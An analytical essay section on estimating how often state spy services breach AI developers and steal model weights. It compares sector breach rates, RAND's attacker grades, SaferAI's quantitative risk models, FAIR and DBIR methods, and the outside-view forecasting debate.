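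Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, replies to Cheng by looking at the attributes that define a class. He illustrates the problem with Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, since most Quakers are pacifists and most Republicans are not. Feature selection methods keep the attributes that make a difference to the outcome and drop the rest. To apply them to breaches, an analyst would have to find out whether espionage is more frequent at firms with attributes such as valuable code or old network equipment. This would require knowing how many unbreached firms have those attributes, but counts of firms exist for little beyond industry, location and size.

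### Discounting old data

All of these methods give a firm-year from 2023 the same weight as one from 2026. If foreign governments' interest in AI developers is rising, the early years are weaker evidence of the current risk. The simplest correction is to multiply both the breaches and the firm-years by a factor below one for each year of age. If the weight halves every year, the six developers' four years count as 6 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125), or 11.25 firm-years instead of 24. With b = 100 and no breaches, the estimate rises from 1.0% to 1.2%.

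Discounting older years also limits how much we can learn from a clean record. If weights fall by 30% a year, six developers can never accumulate more than 20 effective firm-years, however long they go without a breach.

Discounting an old figure reduces its weight but doesn't change the rate. The FBI's figure of nine intrusions in 79 firm-years dates from 2012 and 2013. If its weight halves every five years, it amounts to about 1.5 intrusions in 13 firm-years by 2026. The rate is still 11%, but new data would easily outweigh a prior based on it.

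When attacks are known to be rising, modeling the trend is better than discounting old data. Suppose state attacks on developers double every year and the 1.3% prior describes the latest year. A firm-year from three years ago carried an eighth of today's risk, so it counts as an eighth of a firm-year, as it does with discounting. The two methods differ when an old breach is discovered. Discounting counts a breach from the first year as an eighth of an event, which leaves the estimate at about 1.3%. The trend model counts it in full, because it happened when attacks were much rarer, and the estimate rises to 2.1%. Analysts who expect state interest to grow should therefore be wary of discounting old breaches along with old years that had none.

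Some evidence suggests that interest is growing. The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic accused seven China-based laboratories of trying to extract its models' abilities by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators linked to Alibaba. American security agencies made a similar accusation against six Chinese companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

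Distillation through customer accounts isn't a breach, and the accused are companies, not intelligence services. It does show that organizations in China badly want these models' capabilities. It could also reduce the pressure to steal weights, if a rival can get much of the benefit by querying the model.

Defenses are also changing, so older years are less informative even if state interest stays the same. According to Mediafax, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security infrastructure in August 2026. Attackers have better tools too. Anthropic says state-backed hackers now use AI to carry out large parts of their operations. Without published yearly counts of state attempts on developers, an analyst can't estimate the net trend, so the discount rate for older years is a judgment call.

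## What do AI security risk models use, and would sector figures improve them?

Published models of AI security mostly use expert judgment instead of a base rate. They estimate what attackers can do, but seldom how often attackers succeed against a known number of firms. A sector figure, such as the Information sector's 1.3% a year, could be used in most of these models, though at a different point in each. It would usually be more useful for checking the other inputs than for replacing them.

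### RAND's attacker grades

RAND (2024) sorts hacking operations into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. Because each grade applies to an operation, the same spy service can run a routine OC4 operation against one company and a top-priority OC5 operation against another.

| Grade | Who typically runs it | Rough scale of one operation |
|---|---|---|
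| OC1 | Amateurs | A few days, up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One to three people, about $10,000 |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, insiders | Ten experienced people for months, up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state services, routine work | About 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable state services, top priorities | About 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

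RAND's researchers listed 38 routes to a developer's model weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. With help from 32 experts they interviewed, they scored how feasible each route is, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for each grade of attacker from OC1 (least capable) to OC5 (most capable). The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, so the scores are least certain for the attackers that matter most for state espionage.

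RAND doesn't estimate how often developers are breached each year. Each score is the rough chance that a single operation could use a given route successfully, and the annual chance also depends on the number of operations that year. If each operation has a 20% chance, five independent attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success. RAND acknowledges that more attempts raise the total chance, but it doesn't estimate how many a developer faces.

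An attack also counts as a success in these scores if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even without a complete theft. The imagined victim is an average technology company with only basic security. A well-defended developer should therefore be safer than the scores suggest.

The closest the RAND report comes to a frequency is a newspaper report that American spy agencies ran 231 cyber operations in 2011. If a foreign service ran as many today and aimed 2% of them at six AI developers, each developer would face about 0.8 operations a year on average. But the 2% is a guess, and the count may leave out ordinary spying, since the newspaper's headline calls the operations "offensive".

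RAND had reason not to rely on past cases, because many of the national security experts it interviewed said the public never learned of the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about. A count of publicly known attacks would therefore be too low.

A sector figure wouldn't change RAND's five security levels. RAND assigns each safeguard to the lowest level whose attackers could feasibly use the route it blocks, and feasibility doesn't depend on how often anyone tries. But a sector figure could affect which level a developer aims for and how quickly. Some of the measures against OC5 operations might take five years to develop, and a company that expects a 1% annual chance of a state break-in may reasonably spend less on them than one that expects 10%.

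### SaferAI's models

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, goes further by estimating numbers of attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attackers who use AI as a tool. These models concern the misuse of AI, and none covers theft from an AI developer, but an analyst could adapt their structure:

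yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Each scenario starts with a baseline, the level of harm without useful AI. In the worked example, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, ten gangs each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million. That gives 128 successful attacks and a total cost of about $102 million a year.

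The 6.4% is the product of the chances that the gang completes each step, such as moving through the network (65%) and collecting files (90%), so errors in the steps multiply too. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, tested a reviewer by falsifying three of twelve estimates, after warning him that some might be false. They raised one step from 50% to 85% and another from 70% to 90%, and lowered a third from 90% to 25%. He questioned all three. If he had missed the two increases, the estimated chance of success would have been 2.2 times too high. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, with only one reviewer and three changes.

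In the espionage scenario, an OC5 attacker, meaning a top-priority unit of a leading state, steals missile and aircraft designs from a large weapons contractor using malware that keeps rewriting its own code. As with the other scenarios, the baseline comes from past rates and case studies, and an expert reviewed it. The historical example is Cloud Hopper, a campaign in which the group APT10 broke into companies that manage other firms' IT and gained access to those companies' clients.

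Cloud Hopper is good evidence that such operations work, but it can't show how many attempts failed or how many contractors avoided a breach. The authors acknowledge that there is little data on the number of attackers and attempts. An estimate of how often spies breach a contractor each year would fill part of that gap. The FBI's count of intrusions at transport contractors is the right kind of figure, though few of those firms design weapons.

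The results for this scenario also show how sensitive the method is. When the authors added the help that AI could give attackers in late 2025, the estimated harm from espionage fell. They attribute this partly to their estimators, which for eight of the nine scenarios were language models playing the part of experts. The models predicted that AI tools would slightly slow a skilled spy service. Their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, which lowered the average. The authors advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

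Adapting the model to weight theft raises a problem that the paper describes for any new type of attack. If nobody has ever carried out the attack, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero, and multiplying them to account for AI's help still gives zero. Nobody has confirmed a theft of weights by a state, so an analyst who relied only on past weight thefts would start from zero. The espionage rate of a similar class of firms gives a starting point above zero, but it covers every kind of break-in, so the analyst still has to estimate how many would reach the weights.

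### Checking a model against a known rate

Murray and colleagues already use totals to check their ransomware model. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much as the people in their ten gangs, victims would pay about $600 million a year. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis counted $813 million in payments in 2024. That is close enough to suggest that the model's inputs are reasonable, though several are estimates.

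Breach records allow a similar check for espionage. Suppose an analyst guesses that four capable spy services each make two serious attempts a year on every large technology company, and that 5% of attempts succeed. These guesses imply 0.4 intrusions per company each year, or 28 at ten companies over seven years. The public record for the ten largest American technology companies of 2019 contains three. Either the guesses are too high, or the public learns of only about one intrusion in nine.

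This check would be most useful for the numbers of attackers and attempts, because experts disagree most about those. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change the ransomware scenario, their answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of gangs, than for the chance that a step succeeds. The language models' probability estimates were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but their quantity estimates were as much as 70% lower.

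A known intrusion rate limits only the product of the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, so it can't show which of those two inputs is wrong. Eight attempts a year with a 5% chance each and one attempt with a 40% chance both give 0.4 intrusions a year. In the first case, a security team that got better at detecting failed attempts would have plenty of warning, but in the second there may be no failed attempts to detect.

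*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research organization GovAI, splits risk slightly differently, into what attackers can do, whether they are willing to do it, and the damage. It combines this breakdown with historical cases and a small survey of cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters. It concludes that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop the most powerful kind of exploit, worms that destroy data would plausibly add billions of dollars a year in damage. For theft of model weights, other sectors' records are least useful for estimating willingness, because it depends on how much a state wants one particular model.

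### What AI developers assume about attackers

The largest AI developers' 2025 safety policies described the attackers the companies planned for but gave no yearly probability of theft. Anthropic's policy, which the company has since rewritten, required protection against criminal groups, corporate spies and states that attack indiscriminately, but not against state programs that target the company specifically. Google DeepMind's tied more dangerous model capabilities to higher RAND security levels, and OpenAI's listed the kinds of controls that a highly capable model needs.

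Murray and colleagues criticize these policies for setting thresholds for what a model can do without measuring the risk itself. As a result, nobody can tell how much a given safeguard lowers the risk, or whether that is enough. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several of these developers, recommends that companies state their assumptions about attackers' skills, tools and resources. Stating them makes a policy easier to criticize, but doesn't provide an estimate of how often breaches happen.

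A sector figure could show how much risk a developer accepts by excluding some attackers. If the annual chance of a state break-in is 1.3%, excluding targeted state attacks means accepting about a 6% chance over five years. If the annual chance is 11%, the FBI's figure for transport contractors, the five-year chance is 44%. A board might accept the first risk but not the second. Neither percentage includes the harm a theft would do, which could matter more than the difference between them.

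The best-known published forecast of weight theft is in *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors. In it, China steals an American developer's most advanced model in February 2027, less than two years after the scenario's publication. *AI 2027* describes the fictional developer's defenses in terms of RAND's security levels. It gives a date for the theft rather than a probability, but comparison rates suggest how surprising the theft would be. Over two years, the chance of a state break-in is about 8% at the ten technology companies' rate and 21% at the contractors' rate, and only some break-ins would end in the theft of a whole model. Someone who finds the scenario likely must therefore think that AI developers face a much higher risk than either group, or that most state break-ins stay secret. Both claims are defensible, but each needs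 its own evidence.

### How ordinary companies estimate likelihood

Companies outside AI use industry frequencies more freely. FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a popular method with nearly the same structure as SaferAI's, multiplies how often attackers act against a company by the chance that they succeed, then by the loss from each success. A company that can't estimate the first two numbers can take the frequency of losses from an industry study such as IRIS and adjust it for its own size and defenses.

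The appendix on estimating risk in Verizon's 2024 DBIR offers a simpler approach. Its author, Chris Cronin of the security consultancy HALOCK, uses the open VCDB records in roughly these steps:

1. Take the incidents recorded for the company's industry.
2. Count how often each kind of attack, or each kind of equipment, appears in them.
3. Rate how well the company's own safeguards deal with each.
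4. Combine the two, so that common attacks on weakly defended equipment get the highest likelihood.

In an invented industry with 200 records of attacks, 80 involve web servers and 10 involve network appliances. A company that protects its web servers very well but its appliances hardly at all might need to secure the appliances first, even though they are attacked less often.

The result is a ranking, which is what a company with a limited security budget needs. It isn't an annual probability, because the method leaves out firms that had no incident, so the 200 records would produce the same scores whether the industry had 1,000 firms or 100,000.

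An AI developer could use the method by restricting the records to state attackers and looking at how they got in. If many entered through network appliances, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did, the developer should check its appliances. But the method would give weight theft the lowest possible score, because there is no record of a state stealing weights.

### The case for starting from frequencies

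In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the business strategy researcher Dan Lovallo gave the classic argument for using past frequencies. They distinguish an inside view, which predicts a case from its own details, from an outside view, which ignores most of those details and looks at how similar cases turned out.

Their example is a team Kahneman belonged to that was writing a school curriculum. Its members guessed that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked one member, who knew of similar teams, how long those had taken. The member recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years, though his own guess had been in the same range as everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

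In *Delusions of Success* (2003), Lovallo and Kahneman claim that the outside view helps most with projects that a company has never tried before, because planners are then especially prone to bias and have the least experience to correct it. Lovallo and Kahneman concede that comparable cases are also hardest to find for such projects. By their argument, the novelty of model weights is a reason for estimates about AI developers to draw on break-ins elsewhere, and people who think carefully about one vivid threat will tend to misjudge it.

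The bias could go in either direction. Planners are usually too optimistic about their own projects, and a developer's executives may likewise be too optimistic about its security. A researcher who regularly imagines attacks may be too pessimistic.

Reports of phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages, didn't surge after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's complaint center received about 300,000 phishing complaints in 2022 and about the same number in 2023. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) point out in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that one would naively have expected a large increase. Complaints miss victims who never notice, and better-written messages could mean more of those, but the figures are still some evidence against what was a reasonable prediction.

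The SaferAI study also tested whether experts who disagreed with the group were less sure of their answers, as careful experts should be. It compared each expert's distance from the group's average with the width of the range that the expert gave. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their confidence at all. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for an attacker without AI, apparently having ignored the baseline. The correlations are based on agreement with other experts, not accuracy, but the results suggest that giving people a frequency isn't enough to make them use it.

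### The case against

The main objection is that spies choose their targets and, unlike floods, respond to defenses. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox made this criticism of threat formulas in 2008. He argued that an attacker's choices depend on the defender's weaknesses, so analysts can't estimate the two separately and multiply them.

Suppose a spy service makes five attempts a year on each of two companies, and a fifth of them succeed, so each company has one breach a year. The first company then improves its defenses and halves the chance that an attempt succeeds. Halving its past frequency gives an estimate of half a breach a year. But if the service responds by making two attempts a year on the first company and eight on the second, the first has 0.2 breaches a year and the second has 1.6. The second company's risk has risen by 60% although nothing about it has changed.

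Extortionists are probably more likely than spies to move on when an attack fails, because they can get money from many companies. A spy agency that wants a particular developer's model can't get it from an ordinary software company, so it may keep trying with better methods. If it does, breach rates from comparison firms whose attackers move on would understate the developer's risk.

Attackers can also change faster than the breach records. Anthropic analyzed people and groups who use AI in cyber operations and found that the share it rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of a year to 56% in the second. The growth was mostly in harmful techniques such as stealing stored passwords and moving from machine to machine. Anthropic did the scoring itself, and the figures describe known users, not how often breaches happen. But if attackers in general are improving that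 quickly, breach figures from even two years ago reflect less capable attackers than developers face now.

Another objection is that AI developers aren't like the firms in the records. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2010 that the outside view works well when the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, and that otherwise people just argue over whose comparison class is better. Frontier AI developers have no comparison class as obvious as other school curricula were for Kahneman's curriculum.

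### Kokotajlo's "Taboo 'Outside View'"

Daniel Kokotajlo makes a different complaint in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), written four years before *AI 2027*. He argues that the phrase has come to cover many unrelated habits, including extending a trend, drawing an analogy, deferring to experts and distrusting anything that sounds strange. The research on forecasting supports a much narrower practice, taking the frequency from a class of similar cases, and people then trust the other habits more than that research justifies. He proposes that readers stop using the phrase and name the method they mean, but he doesn't tell them to abandon any of the methods.

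His advice is useful for breach estimates. Someone who says that "the outside view" puts the risk of state theft at 1% could mean the Information sector's rate, a comparison with one chip company, or a security consultant's opinion, and only the first of these is based on frequencies.

One defense of the loose uses is that they all make people doubt detailed stories that seem convincing, and a rough habit of doubt may be better than none. But this habit favors whichever estimate sounds more ordinary. For break-ins by states, that estimate comes from public records, which probably miss most cases.

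### Combining a rate with a judgment

An analyst can set the general level of risk from the frequency, then use expert judgment to adjust for how an AI developer differs. SaferAI's models already work this way, with a baseline and a multiplier for AI's help. If experts think a developer attracts three times as many attempts as a typical firm in the class, but each is half as likely to succeed, its rate is 1.5 times the class's. That gives about 2% a year from the Information figure and 6.5% from the ten technology companies' rate.

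This improves on judgment alone only if experts can estimate the ratio fairly accurately. If they can place it between 1 and 3, the Information figure gives a range of 1.3% to 3.9%, which is narrower than most people's unaided guesses would be. If they can only place it between 0.3 and 10, the range is 0.4% to 13%, and the sector figure adds very little.

Forecasters could test their judgment on companies whose intrusions eventually become public. A forecaster who expects a 40% annual rate at the ten technology companies predicts four intrusions a year. If every intrusion became public, a single year without one would be strong evidence against that forecast. Forecasters who expect 2% and 6% predict 0.2 and 0.6 intrusions a year, and it would take well over a decade to tell which of them was right.
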